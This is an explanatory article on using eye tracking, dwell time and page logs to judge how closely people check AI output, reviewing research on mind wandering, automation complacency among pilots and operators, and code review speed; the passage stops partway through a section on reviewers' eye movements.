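# Eye tracking and dwell time as measures of how closely people check AI output

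## What do eye trackers and screen logs record about how someone reads?

Eye tracking records where a person's eyes point. Most current trackers are video cameras that film the eye, and software estimates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil in the image. Dwell time is how long the gaze stays on one thing, such as a paragraph or a button. Researchers have studied eye movements for over a century, mostly to learn about vision, attention and reading, and some have recently begun to record the gaze of people who work with AI systems. These systems write summaries, reports and computer code that look finished but are sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check them, and an observer can't easily tell whether that person does. Gaze records are one way to try to find out. A cheaper way needs no camera and uses the time stamps that a website or program already stores.

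An invented case shows what each kind of record contains. A council officer has to pass on the results of a water survey. Her screen has an AI summary on the left, the survey report on the right and an Accept button underneath. According to the summary, 12 of 40 samples failed, but the figure in the report is 21. She looks at the screen, glances at her phone, looks back, and presses Accept after five seconds, sending out the wrong figure.

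An eye tracker records where a reader is looking, up to a thousand times a second. A page log records when each panel appears on the screen and when it disappears. A response timer records how long the reader takes to click after the summary appears.

### Ten fixations

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, then jump to another. The rests are called fixations and the jumps saccades. Software identifies both by applying speed and duration thresholds to the raw signal, and these thresholds differ between studies. The researcher also marks out areas of interest, which are regions of the screen for which the software totals gaze separately. In the officer's case, these are the summary, the report and the button. The report is the evidence, meaning the material she can check the AI's output against.

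Her gaze record might look like this, with times in milliseconds from the moment the screen appeared.

| Fixation | Starts at | Lasts | Area of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 240 | Summary |
| 2 | 470 | 260 | Summary |
| 3 | 760 | 230 | Summary |
| 4 | 1,040 | 240 | Report |
| 5 | 1,310 | 290 | Report |
| 6 | 1,650 | 250 | Summary |
| 7 | 1,930 | 280 | Summary |
| (phone) | 2,210 | 1,980 | Off the screen |
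| 8 | 4,190 | 220 | Report |
| 9 | 4,460 | 240 | Summary |
| 10 | 4,750 | 250 | Button |

Nearly every gaze measure in the literature on checking comes out of a table like this one by adding or counting.

| Measure | Definition | Summary | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze dwell | Total time the eyes rest in the area | 1,500 ms | 750 ms |
| Share of dwell | Gaze dwell divided by all fixation time (here 2,500 ms) | 60% | 30% |
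| Time to first fixation | Delay before the eyes first rest in the area | 200 ms | 1,040 ms |
| Visits | Unbroken runs of fixations in the area | 3 | 2 |
| Return visits | Visits after the first one | 2 | 1 |
| Transitions | Moves of gaze from this area to the other | 2 | 2 |

These measures are easy to calculate, but their definitions vary. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, a paper about airline pilots, define percent dwell time as a share of the whole task time. By that definition, the officer gave the summary 30% and the report 15%, half the values in the table, for the same five seconds. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, list looking time, dwell time, total fixation time and glance duration as labels for roughly the same thing, the length of a single visit, and warn that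 the definitions can differ substantially. An ISO standard that they cite, for drivers' glances at the road or the dashboard, includes the saccade that leads into an area and the saccades inside it. The officer's first visit to the report lasts 530 ms if only its two fixations are added up and 610 ms under the ISO rule. Analysts must also decide what counts as a transition. The officer looked at the phone during her second move from summary to report, so a strict analyst would leave that move out.

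Of these measures, transitions come closest to checking itself, since anyone who compares a claim with its source on a split screen will usually have to look from one to the other. But transitions are only eye movements, so they don't show that the reader made the comparison.

### Three different times

The page log records much less. It records visible time, which is how long an item was on the screen, whether or not anybody looked at it. Both panels were on the screen from start to click, so each has a visible time of 5,000 ms, even though she looked at the summary for a second and a half and the report for half as long. That time also includes the two seconds with the phone.

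Decision time runs from the appearance of an item to the person's response. For the officer it is also 5,000 ms, but only because of the layout. If the report had been behind a tab that she opened for one second, its visible time would have been 1,000 ms, while her decision time might have stayed the same. If the summary had stayed on screen after her click, its visible time would have kept growing. Decision time includes everything that happens before the response, including reading, weighing, hesitating, moving the mouse and daydreaming, and the total doesn't show how long each took.

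Gaze dwell is the narrowest of the three. It leaves out the time she spent looking at the phone, including any thinking she did about the samples then. If she had known the survey by heart and checked the figure from memory, her gaze dwell on the report could have been zero.

Researchers can usually infer more from a measurement of zero than from a large one. If a source document never appeared on the screen, the reader almost certainly did not consult it, and a page log is enough to show this. Mumaw and Billman reason the same way about gaze. They argue that people are unlikely to be aware of or understand something they never fixate on, although peripheral vision sometimes helps, and that a fixation doesn't guarantee awareness or understanding.

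### From the screen to a judgement

To catch the error, the officer must have the report on her screen, look at the right line, understand it, and judge that 21 and 12 cannot both be right, in that order. Visible time covers the first step and gaze dwell the second. A comprehension question would test the third. Her click reflects the fourth, but a click on Accept is the same event whether she compared the figures or never thought about them. Decision time spans all four steps without showing where one ends and the next begins.

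Mumaw and Billman describe a similar chain for the flight deck, from fixation through awareness, understanding and projection to action. They illustrate a break in it with pilots who fixated a wrong autopilot mode and did nothing about it. The break can come late in the chain, as when the officer reads and fully understands both sentences but never compares them.

### The eye-mind assumption

To infer what people understood from what they looked at, researchers usually rely on the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980 as part of a theory of reading. It holds that the mind works on a word for as long as the eyes rest on it, so gaze duration measures processing time. If this were literally true, a gaze record would show which word a reader was thinking about at each moment.

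In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed program code, some of it labelled as coming from a large language model. They counted a fixation when the gaze rested on a spot for at least 200 ms, and took this to mean that the participant was "actively processing (not just looking at)" it. They also used the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations, as a proxy for thoroughness, with shorter saccades indicating closer inspection.

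There is good evidence for a loose version of the assumption. Hooge and colleagues describe an experiment by Rayner and Duffy in which people read sentences that differed in a single word, such as "The exhausted steward left the plane" and "The exhausted student left the plane". The two words are equally long, but "steward" is rarer in English, and readers' eyes stayed longer on the rarer words. Recognising the word must have affected how long they looked at it. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) compared highly skilled with less skilled university readers and found that fixation duration predicted comprehension. That result concerns differences between people, though, whereas the officer's case depends on whether one person was paying attention to one particular sentence.

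Attention can be somewhere other than the point of gaze. Rayner (2009) calls it well known that people holding their eyes still on a target in a simple task can attend to things elsewhere in the visual field. He also thought that in more complex tasks attention mostly coincides with the eyes or runs slightly ahead to where they will land next, so the gap is small in ordinary reading. It still matters when researchers draw an area of interest around a single word, because readers often recognise a short word while their eyes rest on the one before it. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) analysed Finnish data in which readers skipped words of fewer than five letters more than 75% of the time. If English readers do anything like this with "not", they may have read the most important word in a summary even when the eye tracker records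 no dwell time on it.

### Reading with the mind elsewhere

The worse failure is that a reader's eyes can keep moving through a text while the reader thinks about something else. Most people have reached the bottom of a page with no idea what they just read. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies estimating that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something unrelated to the task. The range is probably wide partly because the studies used different tasks and definitions.

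*Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) used an eye tracker to record readers zoning out. Four undergraduates were paid to read all of *Sense and Sensibility* on a screen, which took each of them 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. The students pressed a key whenever they noticed that they had zoned out. Every two to four minutes the computer also asked whether they were zoning out at that moment, and on average they said yes to 9.3% of these prompts, with individual rates from about 4% to 15%. They answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

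The researchers then compared the eye movements that came before a "yes" with those that came before a "no". In the 30 seconds before a prompt caught them zoning out, readers looked at each word for longer than in normal reading. In normal reading, fixation times depended on how long and how common a word was and on whether it ended a clause, but these factors had much less effect in mindless reading. If dwell time were taken as a sign of care, mindless reading would have seemed more careful than attentive reading.

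Four readers is a very small sample, and later experiments have had mixed results on the lengthening. Mézière and colleagues pooled 16 datasets, including this one, and compared mind wandering with attentive reading on 11 eye-movement measures, expressing each difference in standard deviations. The difference was 0.02 for gaze duration, the time spent on a word when the reader first encounters it, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.16. For total reading time per word it was 0.07, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.24. Total time for a whole passage tended to be longer when the mind wandered, but only three datasets had this measure and the interval again included zero. On present evidence, then, the total time that a dwell-time study reports is about the same whether or not the reader is following the text.

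Readers whose minds wandered did skip more words (a difference of 0.24) and make fewer fixations on each word (0.90). The second difference is larger, but it rests on four datasets that vary a great deal. Two of them come from a study in which raters identified mind wandering by looking at plots of the eye movements, so some of the effect may be circular.

Gaze data can still be useful. Mézière and colleagues also cite machine-learning studies that predicted mind wandering from many gaze features with accuracies between 59% and 74%, which is better than chance but far too low to judge one reader on one page. In both their data and Reichle's, the most telling sign is whether the eyes respond to the difficulty of the words. Checking for this requires word-by-word gaze data and a text whose properties are known in advance, and a page log provides neither.

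A long look is also ambiguous for other reasons. Hooge and colleagues point out that people look longer at things they like and at things that are hard to see or understand. The officer might dwell on a sentence because she doubts it or because it is badly written.

### Scrutiny needs an outcome

Employers and safety researchers care about scrutiny, which means examining an output in a way that could reveal an error in it. No instrument records scrutiny, so it always has to be inferred, and the officer's gaze record shows how weak the inference can be. Her record looks good because she visited the report twice and returned to the summary each time. But its ten rows would be the same if she had compared the dates of the survey and never reached the failure count, or if her eyes had rested on "21" while she was thinking about a message on her phone.

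Someone is really checking output if they would catch a mistake in it. Researchers can test this with seeded errors, mistakes they place in the output on purpose to see who notices. *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply* (Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2012) used seeded errors to study mindless reading, and counted a reader as reading mindlessly if they passed over an error. Thirty students aged 17 to 20 read 50 easy stories in German. The errors included made-up words and sentences that contradicted common knowledge or the sentence next to them. The students had to signal whenever the text stopped making sense.

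Readers were less likely to notice errors that required thinking about meaning than errors visible in a single word. This matters for checking AI output because a wrong figure in a fluent summary looks normal until the reader connects it with something else. Fixations before an overlooked error were no longer than usual, contrary to Reichle's pattern, though word frequency had a weaker effect for long words. The durations of individual fixations did have some predictive value, indicating about five seconds ahead that a reader would miss a made-up word. One limitation is that these readers knew there were errors to find, which most people don't know when they open a summary.

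Schad and colleagues also counted responses to passages without errors. A hit is flagging an output that is wrong, and a false alarm is flagging one that is right. Someone who flags everything will score a hit on every error without reading, so the number of hits means little without the number of false alarms. The officer flagged nothing and accepted a wrong output, which is called over-reliance in this literature.

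Outcomes are also incomplete evidence, because a conscientious reader can miss an error she lacks the knowledge to recognise, and a careless one can find it by luck. Gaze data help to show where the check failed. An officer who never looked at the report needs different help from one who looked straight at "21" and let it pass. Mumaw and Billman recommend the same combination for pilots, with fixations to show what a pilot looked at and control actions as perhaps the gold standard, since a correct action implies that the earlier steps succeeded.

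Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code that their participants reviewed, to make the task realistic, but told them that nobody would assess their performance and did not score which faults they found. Their recordings therefore show how long reviewers looked at each piece of code, but not whether those who looked longer found more faults.

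## What did studies of people monitoring automation find?

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators began with the many accidents and near misses in which a crew failed to notice what an automated system was doing. They wanted to know whether the crews had been looking.

*Eye tracking in the cockpit* reviews more than 60 years of research on aircrew eye movements, in simulators and in real aircraft. Airlines have become more interested in eye tracking since a series of accidents that Mumaw and Billman list. In one, the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 lost track of their falling airspeed on approach. An industry group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, analysed 18 such events and found that in every one the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path before they lost awareness of it, sometimes because they had decided to do paperwork. Analysts also found ineffective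 alerts, faulty sensor data and crews with a poor understanding of the automation. More practice at scanning the instruments might help a crew that stopped looking at them, but it would do little to correct a misunderstanding of what they showed. Flight recorders don't store gaze, so researchers used simulators to study where pilots look.

### How often should an operator look?

Failing to monitor automation closely enough is usually called complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a questionnaire on people's tendency towards it. They report that most definitions share three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result.

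Many researchers recorded that an operator missed a failure or responded too slowly and called that complacency, without measuring how closely the operator had been monitoring. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, since the miss is both the evidence for complacency and the thing complacency is supposed to explain. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made a stronger objection in 2000. An operator with several things to watch can't watch all of them continuously, so even one who divides her attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out the best schedule of looks and then show that she looked less often than that.

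John Senders had already found a way to calculate how often an observer needs to look at an instrument. In a 1964 experiment, people watched a set of dials whose pointers moved at different speeds and had to notice whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Senders applied a theorem from communications engineering, which states that if a signal contains no oscillation faster than W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. An observer who looks at a dial that often can therefore follow everything the pointer does.

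Here is an invented panel with three dials, assuming that each look takes half a second.

| Dial | Fastest full swing takes | W (cycles per second) | Look once every | Looking time per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil temperature | 40 s | 0.025 | 20 s | 1.5 s |
| Oil pressure | 10 s | 0.1 | 5 s | 6 s |
| Airspeed | 4 s | 0.25 | 2 s | 15 s |

Watching the three dials takes 22.5 seconds of every minute, which leaves time for other work. A fourth dial that could swing back and forth in one second would need a look every half second, which would take up the whole minute by itself.

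This panel illustrates Moray and Inagaki's objection. Suppose a warning light next to the oil pressure dial comes on for one second. An operator who looks there for half a second every five seconds will miss the light about 70% of the time, even though she is doing exactly what the schedule for the dial requires.

People behave roughly as Senders predicted. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, repeated the dial experiment with modern eye trackers and closely reproduced the original results. Looking also depended on how much a dial stood out and how much effort it took to scan the whole display. One of Senders's models allows for such influences, and for what the observer already knows about the signal. In the same experiment, participants' eye movements predicted their task performance better than a standard test of situation awareness did. Such a test measures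 how much someone knows about the current state of the system. Eisma concludes that gaze is a good guide to performance mainly in simple tasks. That seems right, because finding out where a pointer is takes little more than looking at it.

It is harder to agree on the right monitoring schedule when one of the tasks is automated. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. Merritt and colleagues report that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) covers much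 of this literature, thought that moving attention away from an automated task could be rational, particularly if the automation is very reliable. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on how heavily the researcher penalizes a missed failure.

### Attention moves to the manual task

Operators seem to neglect automation mainly when they have other tasks. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, participants who had other tasks at the same time were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task.

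Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions with controllers. An automated aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without the aid than with it. According to Merritt and colleagues' summary of the gaze results, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than operators who caught them. The complacency account predicts this pattern, but the comparison can't show that looking more would have helped the operators who missed the errors to catch them.

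*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) varied the errors that the automation made. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft. They had to navigate to targets and report on them, search the camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watch a set of gauges for system failures. There were ten failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alerts. A second heard a sound at every failure and at no other time. A third had alerts that were 60% reliable, with three false alarms and one missed failure. The fourth group's alerts were equally reliable but missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots whether the alerts were perfect and, if not, whether they tended to give false alarms or miss failures.

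| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of dwell on gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of dwell on camera image, quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before first look at gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
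| Response time, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

The pilots with perfect alerts looked at the gauges less than half as much as the pilots without alerts, yet caught every failure because the alerts flagged them all. The pilots whose alerts missed failures sensibly watched the gauges more than anyone else. Wickens and colleagues note that this extra attention did not improve their detection of failures. It also took their eyes off the camera image, where they found 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for the pilots without alerts.

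That comparison is limited because the dwell figures come from quiet periods, when all four groups detected every failure, while the differences in detection come from busy ones. The table also doesn't show whether the individual pilots who looked longest missed the most failures. The groups were small, and the shares for the four screen areas add up to 104% to 111% in each group, which the paper does not explain. The differences between groups probably mean more than the exact values.

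Wickens and colleagues use Meyer's distinction between relying on an alert while it is silent and complying with it when it sounds. The pilots who heard many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with four seconds for the pilots whose alerts mostly missed failures. In quiet periods, the pilots who heard many false alarms also looked at the gauges about twice as much as the pilots with perfect alerts, although their own alerts caught nearly all the failures too. Wickens and colleagues suspect that these pilots distrusted the alerts, which is a common interpretation of long monitoring times.

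Wickens and colleagues also tried to measure how long these pilots spent checking. Compared with perfect alerts, frequent false alarms delayed the response by about 19 seconds but the first look by only 11.5. They attribute the remaining 7.5 seconds to pilots examining the gauges to confirm the alert. But in the group without alerts, the average first look came after 19 seconds and the average response after 11.5, and pilots can hardly have responded before they looked. The two averages probably cover different sets of failures, in which case subtracting one from the other doesn't give a reliable checking time.

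### Counting what operators opened

A finished text doesn't change while someone reads it, so a sampling rate is of no use as a standard for checking it. The standard for checking a summary would have to be a list of the things the reader should compare. A series of process control studies from the Berlin Institute of Technology used this kind of standard.

Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that ran by itself, and stepped in when it developed a fault. An automated aid announced the fault, diagnosed it and recommended what to do. The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis were hidden until the participant opened them, and the computer logged which ones the participant opened. For each diagnosis, the researchers could list the readings an operator needed to be sure it was right. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings had done 75% of the necessary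 checking. This measure doesn't require an eye tracker. It also doesn't depend on whether the operator made a mistake, so it avoids the circularity that Merritt and colleagues criticize.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used such a simulation with 24 participants. During training, some experienced failures that the alarm missed, while the others only heard that this might happen. Those who had experienced the misses were less complacent towards the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors, which are failures to act because the automation gave no signal. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and were just as likely to follow a wrong one (a commission error). They seem to have become more careful about the function that had failed while still trusting the rest of the system.

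Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two experiments that compared aids that took over different amounts of the work and tracked how people's behaviour changed as they gained experience with an aid. Complacency occurred with every aid. Seeing an aid fail affected people more than seeing it work well.

Their most useful finding is about people who followed wrong advice. Some had not opened all the readings they needed, as the complacency account would predict. Others had opened the reading that contradicted the aid and taken it in, but discounted it. Still others had opened it without really processing it. A log of opened readings identifies only the first group, so a measure of verification based on that log would count the other two groups as having checked fully.

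### Looking without seeing

The same thing happens with gaze. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator and introduced automation faults without warning. In the part that Mumaw and Billman describe most fully, the researchers set the autopilot during the cruise to a mode called VNAV ALT, which keeps the aircraft at its altitude past the point where it should start to descend. Small letters on the display in front of the pilot show which mode is on.

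Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine had fixated the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Scoring gaze alone would have counted those nine failures as successful monitoring. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

In Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, ten airline crews of two pilots flew more than 230 approaches in a NASA simulator in 2013. In 28 of these flights, another aircraft came too close to theirs, and the navigation display showed it. In 13 of those 28, neither pilot mentioned the other aircraft while they still had plenty of height to react, and in six of those 13, nobody mentioned it at all.

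During these conflicts, at least one of the pilots was looking at the navigation display about 27% of the time, the same as in the rest of the flight. Each look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average. Dill and Young judged that long enough to spot the problem, and suspected inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while busy with something else.

Dill and Young list several other explanations. The crew may have been looking at a different part of the navigation display, which the data can't rule out because the area of interest was the whole display. Anyone who draws one large area around a whole AI answer will have the same problem. The pilots may also have taken the other aircraft for a normal part of the simulation. And the researchers counted an aircraft as noticed only if somebody spoke about it, so they would have counted a pilot who saw it and kept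 quiet as having missed it.

Whether crews noticed the other aircraft seems to have depended more on what the event looked like than on how much they looked at the display. The strongest clue is the difference between the three scenarios. Crews noticed the aircraft in nine of ten flights when it drifted across early, but in one of seven when it cut across quickly at a late stage.

Dill and Young also studied how pilots checked the mode display. The pilot flying looked at it about every 9.5 seconds on average and the other pilot about every four, usually for less than two seconds. In the five seconds before and after a mode change, they looked at it slightly less than in normal flight, so the change evidently didn't draw their eyes. To notice the change by glancing at the display afterward, a pilot would have to remember what it had shown before and compare the two, and gaze data can't show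 whether the pilot did so. The same is true when someone checks a summary against their memory of its source.

Merritt and colleagues cite two studies that moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking, and complacency persisted in both. They conclude that complacency results from where people allocate their attention and not simply from where they look.

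Parasuraman and Manzey's review attributes these failures to limited attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, operators give the automated task less attention. They may look at the evidence less often, or look just as often but take in less, which would explain why the people in Berlin opened the contradicting reading and still followed the aid. Because the automation is usually right, neither habit tends to cause problems, and both become more natural with each uneventful hour. On this account, the lapse has the same cause whether or not it shows up in a log of gaze or clicks.

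The account fits the evidence well but is hard to test, because researchers have to infer attention from the same errors it is meant to explain. Merritt and colleagues see a similar circularity in inferring complacency from a missed failure. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They say neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with what an automated aid indicates. This claim goes further than the Berlin evidence, in which experiencing missed alarms did reduce omission errors, though the improvement was narrow.

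### What gaze leaves out in the cockpit

Mumaw and Billman use results like these to argue that trainers shouldn't use eye tracking as the sole measure of a pilot's awareness. One reason is that pilots' minds wander, as other readers' do, although one study they cite found that pilots can prevent this when they expect a short, important period. A pilot can also look at a display while thinking about something she hears, such as a complicated new instruction over the radio.

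Expectation can make people miss more than distraction does. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice unexpected events in the same place, including someone in a gorilla suit walking through. Mumaw and Billman connect this with the take-off of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check of the flaps did not reveal that their setting was wrong. The crew were looking for confirmation, as most people do when they check the source of a summary they already believe.

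Gaze data can also underestimate awareness because, as Mumaw and Billman point out, an operator may be aware of things she never fixated. Peripheral vision is good at picking up movement, so a pilot can notice that the airspeed scale is moving quickly, or that the other pilot is reaching for something, while looking elsewhere. Often she then looks at it directly, and the tracker records that look but not what prompted it. If she doesn't look, the tracker records nothing. This weakens the case for treating zero dwell time as a lack of awareness, though less for documents than for cockpits, because a figure in a paragraph on the other side of the screen isn't legible in peripheral vision.

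Experience also makes the length of a look harder to interpret. Pilots usually know what value they are about to see, so they can confirm it quickly and will notice if it's wrong. A few studies suggest that shorter fixations are a mark of skill, because experts extract information faster. A short glance may therefore come from an expert who knows what should be there or from someone who is barely checking. Scan patterns don't reliably distinguish the two, since researchers have validated only a few patterns, for a small set of instruments. Dill and Young found no consistent pattern across their pilots.

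Mumaw and Billman would use eye tracking alongside other measures. A trainer can watch what pilots do, listen to what they say to each other, or briefly hide the display and ask for the current value of a reading. Each method has drawbacks. Questions during a flight give pilots a reason to monitor just so they can answer, and questions afterwards also test memory.

None of these measures would show whether a pilot knows what a reading means. The nine pilots who fixated the wrong mode may not have registered which mode it was, or may have read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft would then stay level. Their gaze would be the same in both cases, so Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also asked the pilots to explain how each mode behaves.

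## Does slower code review find more defects?

In code review, a programmer reads code, usually a colleague's, to find mistakes, which programmers call defects or bugs. The reviewer works out what the program would do by reading the code rather than running it, and compares that with what it should do. Reviewing code is therefore more like checking a summary than watching dials.

Software teams have counted defects and logged review time for decades, which gives researchers far more data than a laboratory could collect. But nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so a review that finds none could mean that the reviewer was careless or that the code was clean. Teams also count very different things as defects. Khojah and colleagues cite a classification by Beller and colleagues in which only 15% of the changes that resulted from reviews corrected how a program worked. The rest improved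 things like structure or documentation.

People who recommend slow review may mean that reviewers should spend longer on the whole file, look longer at the faulty line, or read everything once before concentrating on any part. The evidence for these claims comes from different studies, and it is stronger for some claims than for others.

### Lines per hour

Studies of whole files mostly use the review rate, which is the number of lines or pages divided by the logged time. A reviewer who spends half an hour on 200 lines has a rate of 400 lines an hour.

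Developers often quote the figures in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a trade article, not peer-reviewed research. It recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and limiting each review to 200 lines, or 400 at most. These figures come from charts that compare the size and speed of reviews with their defect density, the number of defects found per line. Defect density adjusts for the amount of code, but not for the reviewer's skill or the code's difficulty.

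Density is also linked to speed by definition, because both are calculated from the number of lines reviewed. For example, two ten-minute reviews might each find one defect. If the first covers 20 lines, its speed is 120 lines an hour and its density is 50 defects per thousand lines. If the second covers 200 lines, its speed is 1,200 lines an hour and its density is 5. The faster review looks ten times worse, although both reviewers found the same number of defects in the same time. The second reviewer may have missed nine defects, or the longer file may have been mostly routine code with only one defect. A chart of density against speed would look the same in both cases.

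Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in the peer-reviewed paper *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other. The programmers followed the Personal Software Process, logging the time they spent and the defects they found in their own work. Kemerer and Paulk measured the share of a program's defects that the review removed. They could estimate the total because later testing finds many of the defects that reviewers miss. Review rate still predicted the share removed after their statistical models allowed for the developer's ability and other factors. They judged 200 lines an hour or less an effective rate, at which code reviews caught more than half of the defects.

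Kemerer and Paulk's study is the best evidence that reviewers miss defects when they rush through a file. But the researchers did not assign review speeds, so a programmer may have slowed down for reasons that also helped her catch more defects, such as having a free afternoon. The programmers were also reviewing their own code. An author knows what she meant to write, whereas someone checking an AI's output has to work that out, and she may also read code differently if she believes a machine wrote it.

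NASA's records cover more reviews but are less tidy. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data from 2,529 inspections in 81 projects. An inspection is a formal meeting in which several people review a document together. The documents included code, requirements, designs and test plans. NASA recommended a range of speeds, in pages per hour of meeting, based on inspections in the early 1990s. Shull and Seaman compared the inspections that kept to this range with those that did not.

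| Date of inspection | Average defects found, within the recommended range | Average defects found, outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 and earlier | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |

In the older inspections, teams that kept to the recommended speed found twice as many defects, and chance is very unlikely to explain this (p < 0.0001). In the newer ones there was practically no difference (p = 0.5), though 23 inspections are too few to rule one out. The report is not peer-reviewed, and Shull and Seaman call its results preliminary. They analyzed some project types separately but did not adjust for reviewers' skill.

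The older result may also be partly due to reverse causation. Each defect that somebody raises in a meeting takes time to discuss, so finding more defects slows the meeting down.

None of these sources identifies a reading speed below which slowing down further stops helping. The trade article's ceiling of 500 lines an hour is two and a half times the rate that Kemerer and Paulk recommend. Shull and Seaman plotted the number of defects against meeting length and found no natural threshold. In their results, inspections within the recommended page rate found more defects in total and per page, but fewer per hour of work. How slowly a team should read therefore depends on how serious a missed defect would be.

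### What logged time includes

In an earlier analysis, Shull and Seaman had found that the recommended speed helped in the newer inspections too. The benefit disappeared after they corrected the meeting times and switched to a statistical test better suited to skewed data. Some NASA centres had multiplied the length of each meeting by the number of people in it, so a one-hour meeting of five people was recorded as five hours. A few inspections had recorded lengths of up to 50 hours or more, probably because the team had split them over several meetings. Shull and Seaman discarded every length above four hours.

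A tool that logs the time from opening a file to approving it has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it counts interruptions as review time. If a reviewer has a 200-line file open for two hours but spends 90 minutes of that in an unrelated meeting, the log records 100 lines an hour when she was reading at 400. If such interruptions happen at random, they will usually make a real link between speed and defects look weaker than it is. They also make any individual reviewer's figure close to useless as a sign of care.

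Even in a laboratory, people spend much of their time on things other than reading code. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, tracked the gaze of 21 programmers as they looked for real bugs in three large programs. For each bug, participants had a report describing what went wrong and up to 30 minutes to find the line that caused it. The task differs from code review, where the reviewer doesn't know in advance that something is wrong. An average attempt took about 20 minutes and included 838 fixations on the code, which lasted a little over 0.4 seconds each, or about six minutes in total. Participants spent much of the remaining time reading the bug report and some of it writing their answers.

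Smith and colleagues graded each answer on a five-point scale and compared the attempts that came close to the right line with those that did not. The more successful attempts averaged 888 fixations and the less successful ones 820, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Average fixation length was also nearly the same in both groups.

This doesn't contradict Kemerer and Paulk, because the two tasks end differently. A programmer hunting for a known bug stops when she thinks she has found it, so she spends less time on bugs she finds easily than on ones that baffle her. Participants nearly always located the easiest of the eight bugs, taking under 11 minutes on average, but spent about 21 minutes on each of two that they mostly failed to locate. In an ordinary review, nobody tells the reviewer how many defects there are, so she has to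 decide when she has read enough. Her total time can then reflect her care, although it still depends on how hard the code is.

### Reading it all before settling

In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006), Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eye movements of five graduate students as they reviewed six programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program had one seeded logic error. One program, for instance, was meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to the number the user typed, but it stopped one short, so typing 5 would give 10 instead of 15. The students knew that each program contained exactly one defect. They had five minutes to find it and finished as soon as they explained it correctly.

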